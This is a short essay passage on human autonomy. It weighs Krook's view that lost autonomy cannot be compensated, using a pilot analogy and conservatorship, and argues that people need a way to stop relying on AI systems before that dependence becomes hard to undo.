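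Krook's conclusion depends on his assumption that nothing can compensate for a loss of autonomy. Few people believe this about every decision. A passenger can hand control to a pilot for several hours without feeling diminished, partly because she chose the destination and can take the train next time. His conclusion becomes more convincing as a person hands over more decisions and has fewer ways to take them back.

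A way to stop relying on an AI system is worth having even for someone who trusts it, because the system may turn out to be subtly wrong about what people want. But the longer people go without deciding for themselves, the harder it may be to stop. Similarly, a person under conservatorship can ask a court to end it, but she usually has to show that she can manage her own affairs, which is hard to do if nobody has let her try.
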